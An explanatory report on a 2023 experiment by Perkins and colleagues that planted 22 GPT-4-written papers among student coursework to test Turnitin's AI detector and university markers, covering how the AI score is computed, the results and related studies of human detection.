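# How much GPT-4 text Turnitin and university markers caught: the 2023 experiment by Perkins and colleagues

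## What Turnitin's AI score measures

In spring 2023, Mike Perkins and four colleagues slipped 22 papers written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4 into the ordinary end-of-semester marking at a private university in Southeast Asia. Turnitin's new AI detector found some AI text in 20 of them, and the average share of text it labelled as AI-generated was 54.8%, according to *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education* (Perkins, Roe and colleagues, 2023). The academic staff who marked the papers could see the detector's percentages, and they reported 12 of the 22 (54.5%) to the university's academic misconduct process. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, since the first is a share of text and the second is a share of papers.

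Turnitin's percentage, here called the AI score, is neither the probability that a machine wrote the paper nor a share of the whole document.

Turnitin, a company founded in 1998, makes software that checks student work. In April 2023 it had 16,000 customers among educational institutions, publishers and corporations, according to BestColleges' *Turnitin Launches New AI Detection Tool for College Professors*. Perkins and colleagues chose it partly because it is widely used (the company says over 98% of universities in the United Kingdom use it) and partly because the university where they ran the experiment already had it.

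Most of those customers knew Turnitin for an older number, the similarity score, which is the percentage of a paper that matches text in a large stored collection. A marker can check each match against its source. The AI score gives markers no source to check, because a new GPT-4 essay need not match any existing document and the software can only analyze the wording. Neither score affects the other, so an essay copied word for word from an old article could have a similarity score near 100% and an AI score of zero, and a GPT-4 essay could have the reverse.

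Turnitin (2023) added the AI score to its existing Similarity Report on 4 April 2023, making it visible to instructors but not students. The experiment's assignments were due on 7 April, so the markers were using a tool only days old.

### From sentences to a percentage

Turnitin's AI score covers only what the company calls qualifying text, which means ordinary prose sentences in a longer piece of writing. Lists, bullet points, headings and references do not count. In April 2023 tables did not count either, even if their cells held full sentences. According to the release notes on Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, the company changed this in August 2023 and also fixed a bug that had occasionally highlighted bibliography entries as AI writing. Some of the assignments in the experiment invited tables and bullet points (one asked for a SWOT analysis, usually a grid of strengths, weaknesses,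 opportunities and threats), so the AI score may have covered only part of those papers.

The software then cuts the qualifying text into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, about five to ten sentences each, because a single sentence contains too few words for a reliable prediction. According to Turnitin's (2024) white paper on the detector's design, each segment starts one sentence after the previous one. If each segment holds seven sentences, a 50-sentence paper yields 44 segments. A sentence in the middle of the paper belongs to seven of them, while the opening sentence belongs to only one.

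For each segment the model produces a single number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that AI is highly unlikely to have written the passage, and 1 means that AI authorship is strongly plausible. Each sentence then receives a weighted average of the values of all the segments that contain it. If that average lies above a fixed threshold, the software labels the sentence as AI-generated. The percentage for the paper follows:

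AI score = 100 × (qualifying sentences above the threshold ÷ all qualifying sentences)

The last step may not have worked in exactly this way in April 2023. In its launch FAQ, Turnitin wrote more loosely that it used the average scores of all the segments to predict how much of the text was AI-generated. If every sentence in a paper had a value of 0.6 and the threshold were 0.5, averaging would give 60%, while counting the sentences above the threshold would give 100%. Counting is probably the more accurate description even for 2023, since Turnitin's white paper includes sentence-by-sentence results for the first model, AIW-1, as well as for AIW-2, which replaced it in December 2023.

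Because segments overlap, a sentence that a student wrote shares most of its segments with the sentences around it, and if GPT-4 wrote those, they raise the score of the student's sentence. Seven weeks after launch, Turnitin (2023) published figures consistent with this. Of the human sentences that the detector had wrongly highlighted, 54% were right next to AI writing and another 26% were two sentences away. A very short paper may have only one segment, which leaves nothing to average, and Turnitin warned that the result would then be mostly "all or nothing". That seems to be part of the reason the company raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 in May 2023.

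### Why predictable wording is a signal

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is and picks one of the likelier ones. Over a few hundred words, this makes the text unusually consistent in how predictable it is. People write less regularly. They use an odd verb, or follow a very long sentence with a very short one. A program trained on enough of both kinds of writing can detect the difference, even where a reader doesn't notice it.

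Perplexity measures how surprising a run of words is, so predictable text has low perplexity. Burstiness measures how much features such as sentence length vary across a text. Turnitin did not program its detector to compute either of these simple measures, though press accounts of AI detectors often mention them. The detector is a transformer, the same type of neural network that underlies the language models themselves, and Turnitin trained it on samples of both kinds of writing to tell AI text from authentic academic writing. The company argues that this approach captures patterns the simple measures miss, but concedes in its current FAQ that a particular result can't always be explained. A marker who wants to know why the report highlights one sentence and not the next may therefore get no answer.

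Predictability is only a proxy for machine authorship. Some people write predictably, and Turnitin says its detector is most likely to flag human text that repeats itself, varies little in structure, or paraphrases without adding new ideas. The detector can also miss machine-written text. Instructions that push a language model away from its usual fluent style ought to make its text less predictable and so harder to detect, and Perkins and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions of that kind.

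### What the marker sees

In April 2023 Turnitin's report showed the AI score as a plain number, however low. After launch Turnitin ran the detector on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT and found that false alarms were more common when the score was below 20%. In late May it began marking those scores with an asterisk as a warning. It had considered hiding these scores, but the educators it consulted wanted to weigh the information themselves.

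In July 2024, Turnitin stopped showing exact AI scores from 1% to 19% (on the 16th according to its release notes, or the 8th according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide for staff). New reports show an asterisk with a percent sign instead and highlight no text, but reports from before the change still show the number. Five of the 22 test papers in the experiment had scores in this range, so the markers in 2023 could see differences, such as between 4% and 18%, that markers today could not.

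Turnitin has also changed the model that produces the score. It trained AIW-2 partly on AI text that had gone through a paraphrasing tool, which AIW-1's training data lacked. In July 2024 the company began to show paraphrased AI text as a separate category. In August 2025 it added detection of "bypassers", tools that rework AI text to make it look human. In its release notes for August 2026, Turnitin announced that it had merged paraphrased and other AI text back into one category. The AI score therefore now includes text that AI probably wrote and another tool then altered.

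The largest change to the calculation since then came in October 2026, when Turnitin introduced a new architecture for English papers. Turnitin says the model now gives each sentence a value between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences above a threshold count as AI, the rest count as human, and the AI score is the percentage that count as AI. Turnitin said it aimed to improve accuracy where a paper passes from human to AI writing, which is where the misplaced highlights of 2023 had clustered. A paper keeps its old score after these updates unless someone submits it again, so the scores from the experiment still show what AIW-1 produced in its first days.

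For example, if a paper has 50 qualifying sentences and 25 of them lie above the threshold, its AI score is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%. If the paper also has 10 bullet points, the software drops them, so the score is the same whether the student wrote them or pasted them from ChatGPT.

Now suppose that only 9 of the 50 sentences are above the threshold, giving a score of 18%. A marker in April 2023 would have seen that score and could have checked which sentences the detector had flagged. A marker now sees the asterisk and no highlighting. If one more sentence were above the threshold, the score would be 20%, and the marker would see both the number and the highlights.

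### Recall, false positives and the launch claims

The AI score describes one paper. Turnitin uses two measures to judge how well the detector performs over many papers. Both require labelling each paper as AI-generated or not, and Turnitin counts a paper as AI-generated if more than 20% of its qualifying sentences score above the threshold.

Document recall is the share of papers containing AI text that the detector labels as AI-generated. The false positive rate is the share of wholly human-written papers that it labels as AI-generated. Turnitin illustrates both with an imaginary batch of 100 papers, 40 written by a language model and 60 by people. If the detector labels 30 of the 40 AI papers, recall is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If it also labels 3 of the 60 human papers, the false positive rate is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. Turnitin avoids the word "accuracy", which can be misleading. In a batch with 99 human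 papers and one AI paper, a program that labelled every paper as human would be 99% accurate but would miss the only AI paper.

Document recall doesn't measure how much of a paper the detector caught. A paper written entirely by GPT-4 counts as detected whether it scores 21% or 100%. A detector can therefore have high recall and still miss much of the AI text, so the average share of text detected in the experiment needs to be considered separately from the number of papers with some AI text detected.

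The false positive rate is the share of human-written papers that the detector labels as AI, not the chance that a labelled paper is innocent. In Turnitin's imaginary batch, the false positive rate is 5%, but people wrote 3 of the 33 labelled papers, so about 9% of the labels are false alarms. That 9% would rise if the batch contained fewer AI papers. Turnitin's May 2023 figure of about 4% for sentences is also a share of what the detector labels, because it gives the proportion of highlighted sentences that people wrote.

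In February 2023, before the detector's launch, Turnitin (2023) announced that in its laboratory the detector identified 97% of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing, with fewer than one false positive in 100. Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, repeated the figure of under 1% in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* and added that instructors would need to apply their own judgement, since the rate was not zero. In May Turnitin narrowed the claim to papers with scores above 20%. At a rate just under 1%, up to nine of the experiment's 963 genuine papers would wrongly score above 20%.

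Turnitin tuned its detector to avoid false alarms and acknowledged in its launch FAQ that, as a result, the detector would probably miss up to 15% of AI text. It explained that a paper with a score of 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. That example treats the 15% as a share of the whole paper. If the detector missed 15% of the AI text, a score of 50% would point to about 59%. The company also said that it was 98% confident in the text it did label as AI-written, but that figure doesn't measure how much AI text the detector misses.

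On both readings of the 15%, a paper written entirely by AI should get an AI score of 85% or higher. Only three of the 22 test papers did. But Turnitin's claims were about a detector trained on the output of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the models behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three weeks before the detector went live. After Perkins and colleagues posted their preprint, *Game of Tones* (2023), in May, a Turnitin representative confirmed to them that the detector had not been trained on GPT-4's output.

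## The 22 test papers and the scores Turnitin gave them

Perkins and colleagues chose GPT-4 because OpenAI had released it less than two weeks before they started work, and they knew of no study that had tried to detect its writing. They also wanted to try it under real conditions, with staff marking actual coursework for grades.

The university teaches a UK-based curriculum in English to about 2,000 students, most of whom write in a second language. The article doesn't name the university, but four of the five authors worked there and list British University Vietnam, in Hanoi, as their employer. The study had no outside funding and no connection to Turnitin.

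### From 70 assessments to 22 papers

The team started with the 70 end-of-semester assessments in the School of Business, the largest of the university's four schools. They removed the presentations, demonstrations and exams, which left 25 take-home assignment briefs, and managed to produce papers for 22 of them. Tasks that required primary research, an approved database or a topic agreed in advance were unsuitable, although the team pointed out that students might still use AI for parts of such work. The 22 test papers therefore represent the assignments most open to GPT-4, a little under a third of the original 70.

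The assignments included an essay on credit policy, a digital marketing report, business blogs, personal development plans and reflections on work experience. Standard essays were fairly easy to generate, but the reflective pieces needed a few details specific to the university, such as information about student societies.

The team asked GPT-4 to write in simpler English, as a second-language student might, with real references and some errors. But it tended to return to its usual style, did not readily make deliberate mistakes and kept inventing references, so the finished papers may be closer to its normal output than the instructions suggest.

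The team did not use a paraphrasing tool or edit the text by hand, apart from basic formatting such as bold titles, because they wanted to test what GPT-4 itself produced. The experiment therefore didn't cover students who reword the text afterwards.

The team created the papers between 27 March and the submission deadline of 7 April 2023. Turnitin's detector went live on 4 April, and no customer had early access, so the team could not check drafts against it for the first eight days. For at least the earlier papers, they must have guessed what would lower the score.

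To submit the test papers, the team created one fictitious student in the university's learning management system and enrolled that student in all 22 modules. The team submitted them alongside 963 genuine papers, so about one paper in 45 was a test paper. The number of genuine papers per module ranged from five to 99.

Fifteen markers graded the papers in Turnitin's normal marking screen, with students' names hidden. The university had given them guidance on what the AI score meant. They knew their piles included test papers. Perkins and colleagues had considered keeping this secret, but decided that staff had to be free to opt out of the extra marking. The warning probably made the markers more suspicious than usual, but it could not have affected the AI scores, which the software calculates without input from the marker.

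### The scores

GPT-4 wrote all of the text, so a perfect detector would have scored every test paper 100%. The table groups Turnitin's scores by how its report would display them today.

| AI score | Test papers | Individual scores (%) | Display under Turnitin's current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–100% | 11 | 100, 100, 85, 81, 81, 80, 79, 78, 78, 75, 70 | Number and highlights |
| 20–69% | 4 | 48, 46, 40, 30 | Number and highlights |
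| 1–19% | 5 | 18, 18, 13, 13, 4 | Asterisk only |
| 0% | 2 | 0, 0 | 0% |

Turnitin flagged 20 of the 22 papers (91%), the study's most favorable figure for the detector. Any score above zero counted as a flag. This is a low threshold, because the paper that scored 4% counts the same as the two that scored 100%.

The 91% figure covers only papers that GPT-4 wrote, so it doesn't measure accuracy, which would also have to include how the detector handled human writing. The Cheat Sheet's *New Research*, an issue of a newsletter on academic integrity, nevertheless described the result as "91% accuracy".

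Perkins and colleagues called the 91% promising because they thought any detected AI text was likely to make a marker suspicious. That seems reasonable for a score of 40%, but less so for a score of 4%, which a marker could easily dismiss as an error and which Turnitin would no longer show.

If the 20% display rule had applied in April 2023, the markers would have seen a number for 15 of the 22 papers, or 68%. That is also the document recall as Turnitin defines it, since all 15 scored well above 20%. The 68% figure is better than 91% for comparing this experiment with Turnitin's claims or with other tests.

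The scores also fall into two groups. Eleven papers scored 70% or more, and the other eleven scored 48% or less. The upper group averages 82% and the lower group 21%. The detector therefore recognized most of the text in only half of the papers.

The type of assignment may partly explain this. Six of the papers were personal: three reflections, two personal development plans and a career plan. They scored 100%, 46%, 18%, 13%, 13% and 0%, an average of 32%. The two blog assignments scored 30% and 18%, and the remaining 14 papers, mostly business essays, reports and analyses, averaged 64%. The team thought that the extra details they supplied for the personal tasks made those papers harder to identify as AI, and the scores are consistent with that. But six papers is a very small sample, one of them scored 100%, and one of the two papers scoring zero was an ordinary essay on agile business.

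The two zeros may also not be real scores. The University of Southern California (USC, 2023), which tested the detector in its first days, warned its instructors that for papers submitted before 4 April the indicator would stay blank or show a 0% that was not a real score. Turnitin's *Why is the AI writing indicator gray with dashes*, a help page with screenshots from September 2023, describes dashes for such papers instead, though the display may have changed by then.

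The team was producing papers from 27 March and did not publish each paper's upload date. If they submitted either of the zero-scoring papers before 4 April and never resubmitted it, the detector may not have analyzed it. Nothing in the article suggests this happened. If it happened to both, the detector found some AI text in all 20 papers it analyzed.

### What the 54.8% means

The 54.8% is the mean of the papers' AI scores. Perkins and colleagues correctly label it as a mean in their summary table, but elsewhere they write that Turnitin detected only 54.8% of the total AI-generated content, which sounds like a share of all the words.

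The average score can differ widely from the share of all words that the detector labelled as AI-written. If a 1,000-word paper scores 100% and a 3,000-word paper scores 0%, the average score is 50%, but the detector has labelled only a quarter of the words. The article doesn't give the length of each test paper, so readers can't calculate that share for the experiment.

The 54.8% average also doesn't measure a student's chance of getting caught, which depends on what the marker does with the score. For example, the markers did not report one of the two papers that scored 100%. The average doesn't describe a typical test paper well either, because it falls in the gap between the two groups.

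The figure has another problem, which is that it doesn't match the scores in the article's own table of results. The 22 scores add up to 1,137, and

1,137 ÷ 22 = 51.7%

The 22 scores would have to add up to 1,205 or 1,206 for the average to be 54.8%. Leaving out the two zeros gives an average of 56.9%, and leaving out the two papers that the markers didn't grade gives 55.3%, so neither explains the difference. A single score misprinted 68 or 69 points too low would explain it, but the article doesn't show whether that happened.

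The article does contain at least one slip with these numbers. In their discussion, the team give the paper they number 13 a score of 13%, while their table gives it 46%. Using the lower score would make the mismatch worse, since the average would drop to 50.2%. (Confusingly, 51.7% also appears in the article as the average grade of the papers that markers reported, which is an unrelated figure.)

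The published scores therefore average 51.7%, not the reported 54.8%. By either figure, Turnitin labelled on average roughly half of the text as AI-generated in papers that should all have scored 100%. The median, halfway between the 11th and 12th scores, is 59%.

Three percentage points are also small compared with the uncertainty from having so few papers. The scores have a standard deviation of about 34 points, so if the 22 papers were a random sample of papers made this way, the 95% margin of error on their average would be about 15 points either way.

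The 54.8%, 91% and 54.5% figures are the same in the preprint, *Game of Tones*, and the peer-reviewed article. Perkins and colleagues posted the preprint, the first public version of the study, on 29 May 2023. The *Journal of Academic Ethics* accepted the article on 24 October 2023, published it online a week later under a new title, and included it in the March 2024 issue.

### What the design can't settle

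The emphasis on prompting did change between the two versions. In the preprint's abstract, Perkins and colleagues wrote that the low share of detected text suggested prompting was an effective way to evade detectors. The journal version's abstract refers only to the challenge of detecting AI text when people use such techniques, but the stronger claim still appears in the article's discussion section.

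The experiment can't support the stronger claim, because every test paper was produced with the same kind of prompting. To measure the prompting's effect, the team would have needed a second set of GPT-4 papers, written for the same assignments with plain instructions. The prompting would have looked very effective if those papers had averaged 90%, but useless if they had also averaged about 52%. In the second case, the more likely cause of the scores would have been that Turnitin had not trained its detector on GPT-4.

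Perkins and colleagues did not publish a false positive rate. They say markers reported some genuine papers for suspected AI use, partly because of the AI score, but withheld the number because misconduct investigations are confidential. They also did not publish the AI scores of the 963 genuine papers.

Even with those scores, a false positive rate would be hard to calculate, because "genuine" here means only that a real student handed the paper in. In April 2023 some of those students may well have used ChatGPT, so a high score on a genuine paper could be a false alarm or a correct detection. Measuring false positives requires papers known to be written by people, such as the pre-ChatGPT papers Turnitin used for its own check. This experiment can therefore show how much AI text the detector missed, but not how often it wrongly flagged students' own writing, and a detector could miss less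 AI text by flagging more text of every kind.

Perkins and colleagues point out that their results come from one language model and one business school, and advise caution in applying them more widely. The test papers were also an extreme case in that GPT-4 wrote every sentence. A student might instead write half of an essay and generate the rest, or generate a draft and rewrite it. The results don't show how AIW-1 would have scored such a paper, where its averaging over neighboring sentences would have mattered more.

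The article gives a short description and an AI score for each of the 22 papers, and a grade where there was one. It does not include the texts, so other researchers cannot run the same papers through a newer detector.

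## What the markers reported and how they graded

According to the article's table of results, markers reported 12 of the 22 test papers, or 54.5%. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 35% to 73%. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because only 15 markers graded the 22 papers. Some must have graded more than one, and a marker who is suspicious of one paper is likely to be suspicious of another.

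The markers reported more than half of the test papers. Perkins and colleagues counted formal reports, so their data can't show how many papers markers doubted but let through, or that markers rarely reported their suspicions. They call the markers' detection rate relatively low, which is fair because the markers knew about the test papers, could see the AI scores and had instructions to report anything they suspected AI had written.

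### Which papers the markers reported

Markers reported 8 of the 11 papers with AI scores of 70% or more, and 4 of the 11 with scores below 50%. We would expect this pattern if the score influenced them, but with so few papers, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in five.

For three of the four low-scoring papers, the marker seems to have needed little help from the software. Perkins and colleagues number the test papers from 1 to 22 in descending order of AI score. In cases 15, 16 and 19 (scores of 30%, 18% and 13%), the marker recognized that the paper came from the research team. Those modules had only 10, 6 and 6 genuine papers. The marker of case 15, a business blog, told the team that the lack of personality and visuals gave it away, and that each group of students had a particular company to write about. The marker added that such a paper "could slip through the net"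 in a large class.

Markers reported six of the seven test papers in modules with ten or fewer genuine papers, but only six of the 15 in larger modules. Perkins and colleagues conclude that detectors help less in small classes, where teachers know their students' work. That seems right, but markers had also been warned about the experiment, which doesn't normally happen, and the warning was more useful in small classes. A marker with six students would have only seven papers to choose from, while the largest module had 100.

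If the three recognized papers are excluded, markers reported 8 of the 11 high-scoring papers and 1 of the 8 low-scoring ones. The link between reports and the AI score is then much clearer, but it calls for some caution because the reason for excluding those papers came from the results themselves.

The one remaining low-scoring report is case 13, the personal development plan. According to the article's table, it scored 46% and the marker reported it, but according to the discussion, it scored 13% and the marker accepted it as authentic. The discussion's description fits case 18, a career plan that scored 13% and wasn't reported, so the team probably wrote down the wrong case number. The reports also add up to 12 only if case 13 was reported, as the table shows.

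### Why markers missed the other ten

Perkins and colleagues offer several explanations. Markers may have read a low AI score as a false alarm, or as a small and acceptable amount of AI help. They may have felt they had too little proof. The software was also new to the markers, who were used to the similarity score, where a low percentage is normal.

The low-score explanation fits three of the unreported papers well (cases 17, 18 and 20, which scored 18%, 13% and 4%) and perhaps two more, which scored 48% and 40%. A later experiment supports it. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, showed 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with a report from an invented detector, which gave a score of either 7% or 87%. The teachers then rated how likely it was that AI had written or helped with the paper, on a scale from 1 to 7. The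 average rating was 2.2 among those who saw 7% and 5.9 among those who saw 87%. The higher score also made teachers more willing to demand a revision, remind the student of the rules or ask how the student had written the paper. Every teacher saw a score, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether 7% is more reassuring than no score.

That question matters for cases 21 and 22, which both scored 0%. The software gave their markers no warning to dismiss, and they may have taken the score to mean that the papers contained no AI text.

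None of the explanations fits cases 1, 10 and 11 well. These scored 100%, 75% and 70%, yet the debriefing showed that the markers had believed they were genuine. Lack of proof can't be the reason, because markers who believed a paper was genuine would not have been looking for proof. A habit of ignoring low similarity scores can't explain it either, since a similarity score of 100% would alarm almost anyone. Perhaps these markers did not look at the AI score, or looked and did not trust it, but the article doesn't give their reasons.

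Writing quality doesn't distinguish these three papers from the ones that markers reported. Case 1, an essay on brand management, received 70 out of 100 and praise for "good research and good clear thinking". Case 10, a marketing plan, received 18, the lowest grade in the experiment. Its marker apparently thought a very weak student had written it.

Some markers also noticed a common sign of AI writing but did not act on it. GPT-4 repeatedly invented references, and the marker of case 18 criticized the paper's referencing but gave it 70 and did not report it. Checking whether a few of the cited works existed would have given that marker evidence independent of Turnitin. But the comments don't reliably show what markers can spot unaided, because the AI score was on the screen and may have prompted some of the criticism.

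### The grades

The markers of cases 16 and 19 recognized them as planted test papers and did not grade them. The other 20 test papers averaged 52.3, compared with 54.4 for the genuine papers. Ten test papers scored above their class average and ten below.

The two-point gap depends on how the student marks are averaged. The student average of 54.4 weights every module equally, whether it had five students or 99. Weighting the class averages by the number of students gives about 52.1, almost exactly GPT-4's average. Equal weighting is the fairer comparison because there was one test paper per module, but the gap is small either way.

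Individual grades ranged from 18 to 75. On the usual UK scale, three of the papers earned first-class marks (70 or above) and five failed (below 40). The highest grade went to case 6, an analysis of consumer behavior with an AI score of 80%, which its marker also reported. Perkins and colleagues connect the lowest grades with assignments that expected particular frameworks from the course, or topics and data that the teacher had approved. Case 22 received 37, although neither Turnitin nor the marker had detected any AI writing. The marker complained that the paper ignored the textbook's version of a SWOT analysis and the example on the course website. An AI-written paper can therefore lose marks on an assignment tied closely to the course even when nobody suspects AI use. Case 7's failing grade of 38 needs a different reading, because the students in that class averaged 36.

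Suspecting AI doesn't appear to have led the markers to lower grades. The papers they reported averaged 51.7, and the others averaged 52.9 in the article's table (52.6 in its text). Papers with AI scores of 70% or more were 3.5 points below their class averages, and the rest were half a point below.

This is a weak test, because the papers differed in quality and each had only one marker. Du and colleagues kept the paper the same and found that the detector score had a large effect on the grade. Teachers who saw a detector score of 7% gave the paper about 73 out of 100, and those who saw 87% gave it about 61. When the report also highlighted sentences in red as evidence for the score, the grades were about 72 and 52. The effect may be smaller in ordinary marking, because only 16 of the 214 teachers had used a detector before and no real student's result depended on their answers. The markers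 in the 2023 experiment also had instructions to grade as usual and a separate process for reporting suspicions, which may have kept their suspicions from affecting their grades.

### When nobody warns the markers

Markers at the University of Reading rarely caught GPT-4 text in summer 2023. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted 63 sets of exam answers written by GPT-4 in five psychology modules, using 33 invented student accounts. Real students submitted 1,134 sets. Students took the unsupervised exams at home within a few hours. Three exams asked for four short answers of up to 200 words each, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay. The team used plain prompts and barely edited the text, which should have made it easier to recognize than the papers in the Southeast Asian experiment.

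The markers did not know about the test, and the marking software had no AI detector. The markers flagged 4 of the 63 submissions (6%) for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. All four were short-answer exams, and none of the 17 essays was flagged. The school had discussed ChatGPT in meetings and given staff guidance on spotting misconduct, and some markers ran suspicious answers through online detectors.

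*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, suggests that academics may hesitate to flag such work partly because they can't easily verify that AI wrote it. The markers in Southeast Asia had the same difficulty, but they could cite an AI score when they reported work.

GPT-4's grades at Reading were also better, averaging just over five points above the students' grades, or about half a degree class. GPT-4 did better than the typical student in four of the five modules. The exception was the only final-year module, which had just three AI submissions. The difference from the business school may come partly from the prompts, because Perkins and colleagues asked GPT-4 for simpler English and deliberate errors, and the Reading team did not. Timed exam questions also give a marker less reason to expect material from a particular class.

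### Warnings and visible scores

The Reading markers had neither a warning nor an AI score, so that experiment alone can't show which of the two mattered more. Judges in two other studies were warned but had no detector.

At Oxford, Revell, Yeadon and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, asked seven specialists to grade essays on Old English poetry and then say who had written each one. The markers identified 30 of the 40 GPT-4 essays but also misjudged 4 of the 28 student essays, all written before ChatGPT existed, as AI-written. The grades were again close, at about 60 for GPT-4 and 64 for the students. One marker identified every essay correctly and still gave the AI essays an average of 62, against 65 for the students.

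*Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI-authored reflections?* (Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Imperial College London in which 28 clinical teachers each read four reflections on hospital placements. The teachers knew that students, AI or a mixture of both might have written them. Across all the readings, they recognized 57% of the AI reflections and mistook 21% of the student ones for AI. In the 2023 experiment, personal writing was also difficult for Turnitin, but markers reported four of the six personal test papers. Two of those four came from the modules with only six students.

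| Study | Warned about AI texts | Saw an AI score | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 12 of 22 (55%) | Not published |
| Scarfe and colleagues | No | No | 4 of 63 (6%) | Unknown |
| Revell and colleagues | Yes | No | 30 of 40 (75%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Wraith and colleagues | Yes | No | 32 of 56 (57%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Warned judges caught more than half of the AI texts even without software, which suggests that the warning explains much of the gap between Reading and the other studies. But the Oxford and Imperial judges also had an easier decision, because they had to give a verdict on every text and a wrong guess harmed no one. In the 2023 experiment, markers had to act only if they wanted to report a paper, and a report could start an investigation of a real student. If the 2023 markers had suspected genuine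 papers as often as the Oxford markers did, they would have reported about 138 of the 963 genuine papers.

A warning can also make human writing look artificial. One Oxford marker thought a student's essay read as if a computer had been given the correct facts but had failed to make sense of them.

Visible scores probably helped too, since they strongly influenced the teachers in the experiment by Du and colleagues. None of the four studies in the table varied only the warning or only the score. Separating their effects would take an experiment that gave different groups of markers the same papers with a warning, scores, both or neither.

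### Experience with AI writing

Marking experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI-generated text. Matthews and Volpe (2023), in *Academics' perceptions of ChatGPT-generated written outputs*, showed 16 Australian education academics with years of marking experience pairs of 250-word paragraphs, one by ChatGPT and one by a colleague in their field. The academics chose correctly half the time, no better than chance.

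Experience writing with AI may matter much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared how well different readers could identify AI-written English magazine and newspaper articles. Four people who seldom or never wrote with AI caught 57% of the articles by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, but also labelled about 52% of the human articles as AI. They were close to guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often wrote with AI caught 93% and mislabelled only 3% of the human articles. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or reworked to evade detection.

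The inexperienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones looked for words and sentence patterns they knew the models overuse. Hardly any marker could have learned these by April 2023, because ChatGPT was only about four months old.

However, the five readers were hand-picked and not typical of a teaching staff, and a university normally gives a paper to one marker rather than a panel. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none after the researchers had prompted the model to sound more human. The choice of judges may also explain why larger studies disagree. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell AI news articles from human ones. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) was designed to find the upper limit of human ability, and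 its 19 annotators were right 87.6% of the time across nine languages.

People can learn to recognize AI text if someone tells them when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one human and one by GPT-4o. Those told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest. Ordinary marking resembles the no-feedback condition, because a marker who accepts an AI-written paper as genuine usually never finds out. Perkins and colleagues told their markers afterwards which papers they had planted, and the university then trained all its teaching staff to recognize AI text, but the team did not repeat the experiment to see whether this helped.

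## Other tests of Turnitin's detector and records of its use

### Prompting or an unfamiliar model

The markers in 2023 worked with a detector that missed about half of the text GPT-4 had written. Perkins and colleagues gave much of the credit to their prompts. Turnitin later published figures that point to GPT-4 itself. In its August 2024 white paper, Turnitin gave the document recall of its first two models on several sets of papers:

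| Papers | Number | AIW-1 | AIW-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-4 | 7,610 | 39.7% | 76.8% |
| By Llama-2 | 6,649 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| By Gemini Pro 1.0 | 3,550 | Not tested | 87.3% |
| Standard test set (AI and part-AI) | 2,970 | 89.8% | 91.2% |

By Turnitin's own figures, its AIW-1 detector scored only two in five GPT-4 papers above 20%. In the experiment, it scored 15 of the 22 test papers (68%) above that line, when Turnitin's rate would have given about nine. The difference is larger than chance easily explains (the 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 22 runs from about 47% to 84%). If the prompts had hidden AI text well, the experiment's rate should have been lower than Turnitin's, so the scores give little support to the idea that prompting beat the detector.

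They don't refute it either, because Turnitin had not used simple prompts. It generated its papers with what it calls a complex prompt chain system, which may have made the GPT-4 papers harder to detect. But Turnitin used the same system with Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and AIW-1 caught nearly all of those papers. Prompting could explain the difference only if the same prompts changed GPT-4's style more than Llama-2's, which is possible because GPT-4 was the more capable model.

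In a 2023 comparison, Walters tested 16 detectors on 42 essays by GPT-3.5, 42 by GPT-4 and 42 by first-year students. Turnitin's was one of three that did well on all three sets. If AIW-1 could recognize those GPT-4 essays, something other than the model must have made the GPT-4 papers in the other two tests harder to detect, and the prompts are an obvious candidate.

The Llama-2 result also counts against the rival explanation. Turnitin describes AIW-1 as mainly a detector of GPT-3.5's writing, so Llama-2 was as new to it as GPT-4 was. Being new therefore can't be enough to make a model hard to detect. Detection seems to depend on how much the new model's wording differs from the wording the detector was trained on.

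Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested whether their own detectors, each trained on one model version, could catch text from other versions. They had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, trained one detector on each version's rewrites, and tried every detector on every version. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detector trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, another company's model, but the one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-4. Detection carried over less well between versions that differed more in how often they used particular words (a rank correlation of −0.85).

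So perhaps GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 happened to use similar words, and GPT-4 did not. The effects of prompts and models may also overlap more than they appear to, since a prompt that changes a model's vocabulary could make detection harder in the same way a new model would. Still, when Nakajima and Mizuno tried two other rewriting prompts, the sharp drops between model generations remained.

### Tests on texts of known origin

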